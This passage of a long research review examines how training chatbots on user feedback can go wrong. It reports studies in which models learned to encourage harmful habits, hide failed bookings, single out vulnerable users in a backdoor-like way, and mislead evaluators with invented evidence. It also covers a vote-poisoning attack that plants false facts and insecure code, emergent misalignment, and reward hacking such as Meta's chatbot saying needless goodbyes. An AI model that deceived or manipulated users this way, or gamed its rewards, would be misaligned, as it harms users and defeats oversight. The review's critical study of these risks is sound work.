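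| ArenaHard, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

With selected conversations, the larger model improved on every test. The smaller one gained a lot on general answers but got worse at maths and coding, perhaps because it interpreted the complaints less reliably. The WildChat users who complained about answers did not mean to make a model worse at maths, so this would count as unintended learning. However, the drop was small and may not mean lost ability.

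Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on the logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains did not come from copying those answers.

Self-distillation can also change a model's behaviour very quickly. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who wanted concise, casual summaries for beginners, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. When another simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. The researchers warn that the method can't distinguish a sincere user from one who is steering the model towards unsafe behaviour. The LMSYS users who praised successful jailbreaks were doing something similar.

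### Complaints that spread too far

In one example in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a user asks for a more formal draft of a work email, and the method assigns strongly negative advantages to the words "Hey" and "Quick", which trains the model to use them less. The calculation doesn't limit this effect to work emails, so the model could also become more formal in emails to friends.

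*Different Feedback, Different Updates* tries to set that limit. Its method splits each follow-up into parts and has a model sort them into things that any good answer needed, optional refinements, and material with no clear lesson. Only the first group justifies a change to the model's default behaviour. In feedback from real conversations, Qwen3-8B classed 19% of the parts as needed, 43% as optional and 38% as having no clear lesson.

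The method trains one small set of added weights on the necessary fixes and another to determine whether an optional refinement would help a finished answer. The training data for the second set must include answers that should be left unchanged. When the researchers removed those examples, the IFEval score of a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model dropped from 69.7 to 57.6, about eight points below its score before any training. They suggest that the model made too many refinements and broke instructions that its answers had already met.

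Liu's team found a similar drawback. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, using either the complaint or the original request alone. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the rewritten answers. The complaints helped on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions. The score of Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot model, rose from 6.09 to 6.38 with WildChat answers rewritten from the request alone, and to 6.86 with answers rewritten using the complaint. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, Vicuna's score rose from 26.0 to 28.0 with answers rewritten from the request alone, but fell to 23.4 with those rewritten using the complaint.

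Liu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that complaints teach a model to guess at the user's unstated wishes. Guessing helps with a vague question but can hurt with a detailed request, because the model should do what the request says. Another possibility is that what a model learns from complaints helps with easy questions and does little for hard ones, but that would not explain why Vicuna ended up below its starting score.

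### Training on praise or on dissatisfaction

Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the fine-tuned versions in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the original models had never been trained as assistants, so almost any sample of chatbot answers would probably have helped.

Wang's team used dissatisfaction instead. Their method, DRIFT, pairs each answer that drew a complaint with a new one. The model writes the new answer after seeing an instruction to improve and the whole conversation, including the complaint. Training then raises the probability of the new answer relative to the old one. After two rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%.

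Much of the AlpacaEval gain may have come from longer answers. The score rose by only 3 points, from 39.7 to 42.7, on the version of the benchmark that corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers. If people complain that answers leave things out, a model could learn to write more on every topic, and an uncorrected benchmark would count that as better quality.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran an existing method that treats satisfying answers from the log as the ones to imitate. It made the 7-billion-parameter model much worse, lowering its WildBench score to 37.9. This doesn't prove that complaints are better training data than praise, because the satisfying answers came from older ChatGPT models, while DRIFT's preferred answers came from the newer Qwen model itself. Imitating older answers had also damaged Qwen3-4B in the self-distillation experiments, which didn't involve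 praise.

### Mouse movements and gaze

People also react to answers without writing or clicking anything. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk asked chatbots about Wikipedia topics while a website recorded their mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. In 695 comparisons, the workers chose the better of two answers shown side by side.

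A reward model that read only the text predicted the workers' choices 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. One that used mouse data, gaze data and the lengths of the texts reached 64%. The most useful clues included how long a worker spent on each answer and how far down they read. Accuracy fell more without the mouse data (to 61%) than without the gaze data (to about 63%).

The researchers then used the different reward models to train eight small language models and had GPT-4.1-mini score the answers out of 10. Training with the text-only reward model raised the average score by 0.12, and training with the one that used mouse data but no gaze data raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19, although that reward model was the best at predicting choices. The researchers think that model had fitted the noise in the webcam recordings. Training on the workers' stated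 choices raised the score by only 0.11, but that comparison is not quite fair, because the other runs gave more weight to confident predictions and a stated choice has no confidence attached.

A mouse follows the reader's eyes mainly because people have to scroll through a long answer. Mouse movement therefore measures attention, which an answer can hold because it is useful or because it is hard to follow. The experiment showed no sign that models had learned to waste readers' time. Models trained on the mouse data wrote answers about 11% shorter than before, and those trained on stated choices about 9% shorter. But a paid worker comparing two answers probably reads more carefully than a person who glances at one, and phones have no mouse to track.

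### Edits to drafts

People edit a model's draft because they need the text, and their edits show what they wanted in their own words. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learns from these edits without changing the model's weights. If a user turns a summary into a list, a language model writes a likely reason, such as a preference for bullet points, and the system stores it with a numerical description of the document. For a new document, the system retrieves the reasons stored with the most similar documents, merges them and adds the result to the prompt.

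GPT-4 played the user, with a hidden set of preferences for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and an informal tone for emails to friends. Over 200 rounds, the system's drafts needed less editing than those from competing methods, and its written guesses resembled the hidden preferences. Users can read and change these guesses, much as Amazon's engineers could inspect Alexa's table of substitutions. The method also keeps one person's habits from affecting the model everyone else uses. Gao and colleagues did not change the model's weights, partly because fine-tuning can make a model worse at other tasks and undo the assurance from earlier safety tests.

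Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, do change the weights, and they show that a single edit can supply three different training signals. A developer can train the model to imitate the edited text, to prefer it to the original draft, or to produce drafts that need fewer changes. Their theory rests on an assumption about how users edit:

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi^{*}(y'\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}$$

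Here $q(y'\mid x,y)$ is the probability that a user who receives draft $y$ in context $x$ edits it into $y'$. $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy under a penalty for drifting from the reference model. If $\pi^{*}$ makes $y'$ four times as likely as $y$, a user who receives $y$ is four times as likely to edit it into $y'$ as a user who receives $y'$ is to edit it into $y$.

A pair of texts can enter the log in two ways: the model writes $y$ and the user changes it to $y'$, or the reverse. When we divide the probability of one route by that of the other, the reference model's own leanings cancel out. What remains is the Bradley–Terry formula:

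$$P(y'\text{ is the edited version})=\sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y)-c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

where $c$ is the amount of editing that a draft needs on average. An edit then works like a comparison by an annotator, and a draft that needs less editing counts as better.

However, the amount of editing is a poor guide to how much an error matters. A doctor might change one digit in a drug dose and rewrite a 30-word sign-off. Training that minimises editing would treat the sign-off as the bigger fault. The assumption about users also fails if they overlook a mistake or add one. A model trained to imitate the edited text would then learn the mistake as part of the correct answer.

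Misra and colleagues prove that the three signals have different strengths, depending on the user and the data. Their system trains several models and, once in use, shifts towards those whose drafts need the least editing. It outperformed single-signal methods in two writing tasks, again with simulated users. Simulated users are easier to learn from than real ones. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, a model rated the feedback fully usable in 97% of tasks with simulated users but only 50% with real ones.

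In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark the phrases they liked and disliked. A model rewrote the disliked phrases one at a time, and the researchers trained on each small change. This worked better than training on comparisons of whole answers. It may also teach fewer accidental traits, because the two versions in each pair differ in fewer ways.

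### Abilities beyond the feedback

None of these studies shows a model gaining an ability beyond what the feedback covered. The closest is Qwen3-8B's gain of 0.8 points on MMLU-Pro, since people chatting with a bot seldom teach it exam-level knowledge. But the gain disappeared when the conversations were chosen at random, and the smaller Qwen model did not show it. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* reports almost no change on the same test, even though its models got better at following instructions. The researchers attribute this to the feedback data, which contained many coding, writing and everyday questions but little knowledge-heavy reasoning. Qwen3-8B's better score on maths and coding isn't clear evidence either. Code made up nearly a quarter of the tasks in those researchers' feedback data, which also came from WildChat, so users were giving feedback on coding too.

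This is only weak evidence that feedback can't produce such abilities, because the experiments were not designed to find them. They used small models and thousands of conversations, while a large company could use millions. The benchmarks mostly compare average scores, which can't distinguish a new ability from a changed tendency.

In a better test, researchers would remove every conversation on one subject, such as chemistry, before training. They would then give the original and trained models many attempts at chemistry problems. If the trained model solved problems that the original never did, it would have gained an ability from feedback on other subjects. Researchers would also need to train a comparison model on the same conversations with the follow-up messages shuffled among them. Any improvement that both trained models shared would come from the extra training rather than from what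 users said.

Edits contain clues about the people who make them. A model trained on millions of edited emails might get better at guessing a writer's job or politics from a few lines, much as Kosinski and colleagues predicted private traits from Facebook likes. A test of how much users edit a model's drafts would miss this skill, so researchers could instead ask the old and new models to make such guesses about people whose writing was not in the training data.

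Harmful tendencies could also go unnoticed, because the main benchmarks in these studies cover helpfulness, instruction-following, knowledge, maths and coding. A model could have scored well on all of them even if it had learned to comply with harmful requests from users who praised it after successful jailbreaks.

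## Laboratory experiments in which feedback taught harmful behaviour

Williams and colleagues ran laboratory experiments to find out what a chatbot learns when some of its users reward harmful answers.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 opening situations, such as a message from someone tempted to gamble. Llama answered, and a third model, told to take the user's point of view, rated the answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained Llama on both groups, had the new version hold more conversations, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

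Their training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), suits product feedback because it needs a verdict on only one answer at a time. For each rated answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, it minimises

$$1-\sigma\big(f\,\beta\,[\,d(x,y)-z\,]\big),\qquad d(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $f$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, $d$ measures how much more likely the answer is under the policy than under the reference model, and $z$ is the policy's average drift on that prompt. Training therefore raises $d$ for answers with a thumbs-up and lowers it for answers with a thumbs-down.

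### Four settings

| Setting | What earned high ratings | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit or plan | Almost no harmful replies | Encouraged drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking assistance | No mention that the booking had failed | Almost no deceptive replies | Claimed success, ignored the failure or discouraged the booking |
| Advice on actions | A good experience after taking a risk | Some harmful advice | Left out the dangers, so that many more users took the risk |
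| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | Already inclined to agree | Agreed with even the most extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was considering selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to hide it. In a follow-up version of this setting, the measured rate of harm reached 100% on the most harmful topics. It levelled off at a lower rate on topics such as overeating, partly because the grading model didn't always count encouragement to overeat as harmful.

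In the booking setting, the reservation software always failed, and users couldn't see the error message. They tended to give a low rating when told about the error, and when told that the booking had succeeded, they had no immediate way to check.

In the advice setting, the user was undecided about something risky, such as trying online gambling for the first time. If the user went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model could therefore get higher ratings by making the risky choice more likely, which it did by leaving out the drawbacks.

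### Finding the vulnerable 2%

In those experiments, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is plausible for a hidden booking error, but not for therapy, where many people would prefer honest advice. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings for encouragement, and their profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users rewarded appropriate advice and were described as independent. The model received the profile along with the user's message, much as a commercial chatbot might receive stored memories of a user.

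Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and treated everyone else much as it had before training. Reducing the share of gameable users did little to weaken the effect.

A short calculation explains why so few users are enough. Suppose an encouraging reply gains $g$ points with a gameable user and loses $l$ points with anyone else, and a share $s$ of users are gameable. A model that can't tell them apart changes its average score by

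$$s\,g-(1-s)\,l$$

if it encourages everybody. At $s=2\%$, that pays only if $g$ is more than 49 times $l$. A model that can tell them apart encourages only the gameable users and gains $s\,g$, which is positive however small $s$ is. The share affects how quickly the model comes across enough examples to learn from, but the best-scoring behaviour is the same.

The clue can be unrelated to vulnerability. In one follow-up, half the users were gameable, and their profiles differed from the others only in saying that they liked red instead of blue. The model learned to encourage the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had from profiles that called people gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

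In another follow-up, both groups opened with identical messages and profiles, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It made many mistakes in doing so, but it still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

Training mostly changed what Llama tended to do. Llama could already read a profile and write an encouraging message, and it must have produced at least mildly encouraging replies before training could reward them. The rule linking the colour red to encouragement was new, because the researchers had invented it, and it is closer to knowledge than to a skill. Researchers could test this directly by telling the original model which users to encourage and checking whether it did so as well as the trained one.

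The researchers compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off. An attacker normally plants a backdoor, but here the behaviour came from ordinary-looking ratings.

They also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered, which it had not done during training. The model almost always wrote that the harmful answer was good for the user, and in rare cases it openly stated a harmful aim. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, so these passages are weak evidence of a deliberate plan, but they do show that letting the model reason first did not eliminate the harmful behaviour.

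### Safety training, filters and standard tests

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This reduced harm a little in some settings but did not help much, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which also studies gameable simulated users, reports that safety training can reduce or increase harm, depending on how the researchers design the setting. On political questions, refusals and words of caution lowered the score from simulated users, so the feedback penalised habits that safety training teaches.

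Williams and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried several versions, including one that turned the removed conversations into thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked well everywhere, and it failed in two ways.

In the therapy-talk and politics experiments, the filter removed the harmful conversations and left mostly mild ones, yet the trained model behaved much more harmfully than the remaining examples. This is probably because, even among the mild answers, slightly more encouraging ones got higher ratings. Training therefore pushed the model to be more encouraging, and nothing kept its answers within the limit the filter had set for the training data.

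In the booking setting, the filter could stop the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model then learned a subtler behaviour, talking people out of booking. The filter missed this even though the researchers had told it that users could not see the error and that hiding it counted as deception. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024), a talk on the experiments, gives the example of a user who wants film festival tickets. The model replies that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggests starting with a shorter one. Customers might never suspect this advice, whereas they would eventually discover a false booking.

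Standard tests often missed the changes too. The researchers used two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. In one sycophancy test, the user asks a quiz question and adds a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. In the other, the user asks for comments on work they say they like or dislike. Scores often barely moved, even for models trained only with gameable users. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from the original model. This makes sense, because the quiz questions didn't include a profile of a dependent user.

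Adding safety training made the tests more misleading, because it improved the scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. A developer who relied on the tests would have thought the problem was solved.

### How much the simulation assumed

The users in these experiments were simulated by language models, and in three of the four settings they ran on the same Llama model that was in training. An answer that Llama rates highly may not appeal to a person. The researchers also wrote the vulnerability into the user profiles and decided what gameable users would reward, so the experiments can't show how many real people would reward such answers.

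The feedback was also unusually plentiful, because every conversation received a rating, and training used the highest- and lowest-rated ones. Real users react to so few answers that a product might take much longer to learn the same behaviour, or other influences might outweigh the feedback.

Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, including the booking software that always fails and the good experiences that follow risky choices, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They also argue that the 2% result lowers the burden of proof, since it requires only that a small minority of people sometimes reward harmful answers. This is a fair reply to doubts about the average user. The colour experiment also partly answers the complaint about the profiles by showing that the model doesn't need users to be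 labelled "gullible".

The researchers repeated the experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models, up to the version with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose there too, so the result is probably not a quirk of one small model. The experiments don't show what would happen in a much larger model with stronger safety training, which might resist the pressure better or learn to exploit users more skilfully.

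*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports similar results from simulations that trained models to win over customers, voters and social media users. Sales, votes and engagement rose, but so did deception and disinformation. Language models again played the audience, so the results don't show whether real people would reward the same behaviour.

Williams and colleagues say that an experiment with real users would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They point instead to a study with human evaluators published at about the same time, but that study has since received serious criticism.

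### Convincing people of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on three rewards. For the question task, they used one reward model based on users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, and another based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programming task, they based the reward on only the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had usually written a few simple tests.

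Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the question task, 35 freelancers had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For programming, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
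|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The evaluators hadn't become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the later programs.

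Training made the models' errors harder to detect. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more persuasive. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought of. One such program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's more readable attempt passed 58.3%.

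The ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* challenges the claim that ordinary RLHF taught the models to mislead people. Aaryan Chandna led the later experiments for the critique, and Micah Carroll, who had co-led the simulated-user study, advised. They found that the training code cut the texts, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining part didn't contain enough information to answer the question. They also found that the reward model received none of the text.

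When the text is cut, the model can't learn to answer correctly and its judge can't check its answers. When Chandna's team repeated the original training with the Chatbot Arena reward, the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the full text accounted for most of the improvement.

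They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. About a third of the programming problems had also lost part of their text, but they did not test how much this affected the result.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that many companies have to cut long texts to save computing power, and that a reward model without the text represents people who have no time to read it. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

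The critique succeeds against the claim that standard RLHF does this by default, because no developer who wanted accurate answers would hide the text from both the model and its judge. However, the real evaluators did accept more wrong answers, so the study still shows that a model can learn to mislead people when it can't answer accurately and its judges can't check its answers. Product users sometimes can't check either, as when they ask about an illness or a contract they don't understand. The critics themselves think the danger is plausible and that optimising for user feedback has already misled people in real products. OpenAI's GPT-4o update is the best-known case.

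The criticism also weakens Williams and colleagues' reply that research with real people supports their simulations. The results from Wen's evaluators show that people can be fooled, which few would doubt, but not that a well-designed training process would teach a model to fool them.

### False facts planted through votes

Feedback can also change what a model presents as fact. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied a deliberate attack by one ordinary user of a shared model. The attacker could write messages and vote on the answers, but couldn't access the training system or edit what the model wrote.

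Hundreds of such interactions were enough to change a 7-billion-parameter model for all its users. The researchers used the method to plant facts about imaginary creatures, false financial news and a tendency to write insecure code. The false claims also appeared in answers to questions unlike the attacker's.

To find out how much votes could teach in principle, the researchers also ran a version with the false answers placed directly in the training data, where they made up 10% of 2,000 examples. The trained model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open ones. Its score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who checked only overall ability would have missed the problem.

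This result complicates the view that preference training mostly changes style. Although a vote contains no facts, training on it can make the model more likely to repeat claims from the rated conversation in other conversations. If the model already makes a false claim occasionally, many users who sincerely believe it could unintentionally reinforce it with their votes, although the experiment didn't test that.

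The main doubt is whether the attack would work at commercial scale, because one hostile example in ten is a large share and a company may train on millions of reactions from honest users. But Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of hostile examples matters more than their share, in which case a larger dataset would offer little protection. They did not test the attack on a commercial product, which might also filter out suspicious votes.

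### How far narrow training spreads

Training can also change behaviour that nobody was trying to change. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, harmful behaviour learned on one topic consistently carried over to other topics in the same setting, and often to other settings. Research on emergent misalignment has found that harmful behaviour can spread much further, but the main studies did not train on user feedback. They can suggest what to look for, but they don't show that user ratings would cause the same spread.

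Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws and didn't warn the user about them. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model then praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

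Later work suggests that the effect is less general than this first result implied. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original eight headline questions were picked because they gave interesting answers. Those questions produced misaligned replies about 20% of the time, compared with 6% for a broader set of 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and counted only the difference between them, because almost any fine-tuning can weaken safety training a little. They did this twice for each model. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned both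 times, and three others did so once.

Stopping training early is a possible remedy. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could have stopped before the misalignment appeared and kept at least 90% of the progress on the intended task, which was writing insecure code. But when they trained the same number of models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and stopping early enough to avoid this always meant losing more than 10% of the progress. Reckless medical advice is much closer than faulty code to the harm and deception that the test measures.

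Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, found a similar limit with risky financial advice. They varied how the size of the training steps changed over time, hoping to teach the task without the wider effects, but no schedule gave a meaningfully better result for the same amount of learning. Early stopping may therefore work best when the training data is far removed from the behaviour that worries the developer, and less well for conversations about health or relationships, where the two are closer.

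Similarity also helps predict which questions will draw bad answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test question was to the training prompts in the original model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmful answers averaged −0.73, so closer questions tended to draw worse answers. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut the misalignment by about half on average, although the meaning stayed the same. Li and colleagues argue that the models are generalising predictably and have not switched to an evil personality.

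If the effect depends on similarity, a test that doesn't resemble the training data can miss it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

The researchers also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, the standard tests again found almost no misalignment. When the researchers told the model to format its answers like code, 22.3% of its answers to the same questions were misaligned. Further training on up to 10,000 good examples didn't reliably remove the problem. The therapy model that behaved badly only with certain users shows a similar pattern, although its cue identified users who would reward the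 behaviour.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned outside those tasks, according to a summary by Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Learning to flatter users for a thumbs-up might also lead to wider misalignment, but none of these studies used a thumbs-up as the reward.

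Zhang and colleagues used people's votes, but only to select training text. They took chemistry questions from an online forum and trained one model on the answers with the most upvotes and another on those with the most downvotes. Both models became broadly misaligned, and the one trained on downvoted answers was worse. Since even the most upvoted answers had this effect, some of the misalignment probably came from fine-tuning on any forum posts. The difference between the two models is better evidence that the choice of answers mattered than the misalignment itself.

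## Live experiments on products: Meta AI and Cursor

In most of the laboratory experiments, researchers or language models decided which answers earned a reward, but on a live product the customers decide. Chai, Meta and Cursor have each published A/B tests of chatbots or coding tools trained on their customers' reactions.

### Chai's reward for longer conversations

Millions of people a day use Chai's app to chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to keep these users chatting and coming back. They labeled the chatbot's responses based on what users did in ordinary conversations. In the simplest version, a response counted as good if the user sent another message after it and bad if the user left. In another version, a response counted as bad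 if the user pressed the button to get a different one.

A small reward model learned to predict these labels. At each turn the chatbot wrote four candidate responses, and the app sent the one with the highest score. The chatbot's own weights stayed the same, so Chai could make existing behaviours more common but could not add abilities. For example, if 1% of the chatbot's responses flatter the user, picking the best of four can raise that to about 4% at most.

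The researchers compared three versions of the reward with no reward at all over 30 days:

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users who returned on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will reply | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, conversations grew by up to 70%, but the reward that lengthened them most brought back the fewest people. Asking for a different response is a kind of complaint, and avoiding such complaints seems to have done more to bring people back than prolonging the chat. The paper is rough, with an X in place of some numbers, and its results measure only engagement, so they don't show whether the longer conversations helped anyone.

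The first reward was also biased, because Chai labelled the last response in every conversation as bad, even if the user had got what they came for.

### Meta's training on hearts

Meta chose a signal with nearly the opposite bias. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart. Han and colleagues first checked which reactions correlated with users staying. When the share of hearts in a new user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in their second week were 8% higher. The same increase in the share of thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are only correlations. People who already like the chatbot may both leave hearts and come back, in which case earning more hearts wouldn't make anyone stay.

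The experiment then went through four steps:

1. The researchers collected a million messages, of which 100,000 had a heart. Because hearts are so rare, this was far more than a random sample would contain.
2. They trained a reward model to read up to ten turns of a conversation and predict whether the latest message would get a heart.
3. They trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers and trained on the one with the highest score. All three versions had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, and the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.
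4. They randomly assigned Meta AI users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 (+9.7%) | about 1,280 (+28%) |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to prompts meant to provoke them | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
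| Wrongly refused requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The increase in hearts at the higher weight is solid, with a margin of error from about 19% to 37%. At the lower weight, the increase could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. Both ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent and one enthusiastic user can send many.

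The reward model was also good at predicting changes in hearts. Before this experiment, the team had used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on their answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that those versions produced in live tests. Han and colleagues therefore suggest checking the score before release, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, facts and safety. However, none of the ten versions had been trained directly on hearts, and a forecast can become less reliable once a model is trained to raise it. For the two versions trained on hearts, the average score rose by 18% and 33%, while hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%, though the estimates are uncertain enough that this gap could be due to chance.

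The team reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score are hard to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a drop of 0.07 in the score means people would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 52% of the time, and a drop of 0.25 means about 56%. Few users would notice either difference in a single conversation. The rise in unsafe answers is also small, but it appeared at the lower weight and did not grow at the higher one, so reducing the weight might not have removed it.

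The researchers had tried to filter out the examples that taught the reward model to give valid refusals lower scores. This helped only slightly, so they left the data unchanged and relied on the safety reward to offset those lower scores.

### Needless goodbyes

The most obvious change was in tone. The heart-trained chatbots were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. When a user thanked one of them, it wished the user a blessed day full of joy and love. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Answers stayed about the same length. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues had expected it to improve only tone or style.

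The chatbots also began to say goodbye too soon. When one user typed gibberish, the version trained hardest on hearts said goodbye in reply to each message. Another user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many questions at the end of their answers, such as how else they could help.

This happened because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, as users of Meta's chat characters did with the thumbs-up. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The user was already leaving and in a good mood, so the goodbye did not cause the heart. But the reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, and the chatbot trained on its scores began saying goodbye in the middle of conversations. A closing question has the reverse problem,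 because it invites the user to continue and so tends to come before people leave hearts.

The way Meta combined the rewards may have made this easier. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness reward apparently didn't score the answers that were scored on predicted hearts, and nothing penalised a useless goodbye in those answers. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. A chatbot could still say goodbye to someone who was leaving, but they did not test this approach.

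The team had missed the problem in an earlier check. They wanted to know whether reactions to single answers could teach a model to rank several answers to the same prompt. They took a public set of annotators' comparisons, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it by whether the annotator had preferred it. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs. However, each label still came from someone who had compared two answers at the same point in a conversation, so the labels couldn't be skewed towards the end of a conversation as hearts are.

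The team described only the higher-weight version as visibly hacking its reward. But the lower-weight version also said "bye" nearly three times as often as the original and asked half as many closing questions. People reading sample conversations would notice the repeated goodbyes but could easily miss that the chatbot was asking fewer closing questions.

### How Cursor retrains on coding sessions

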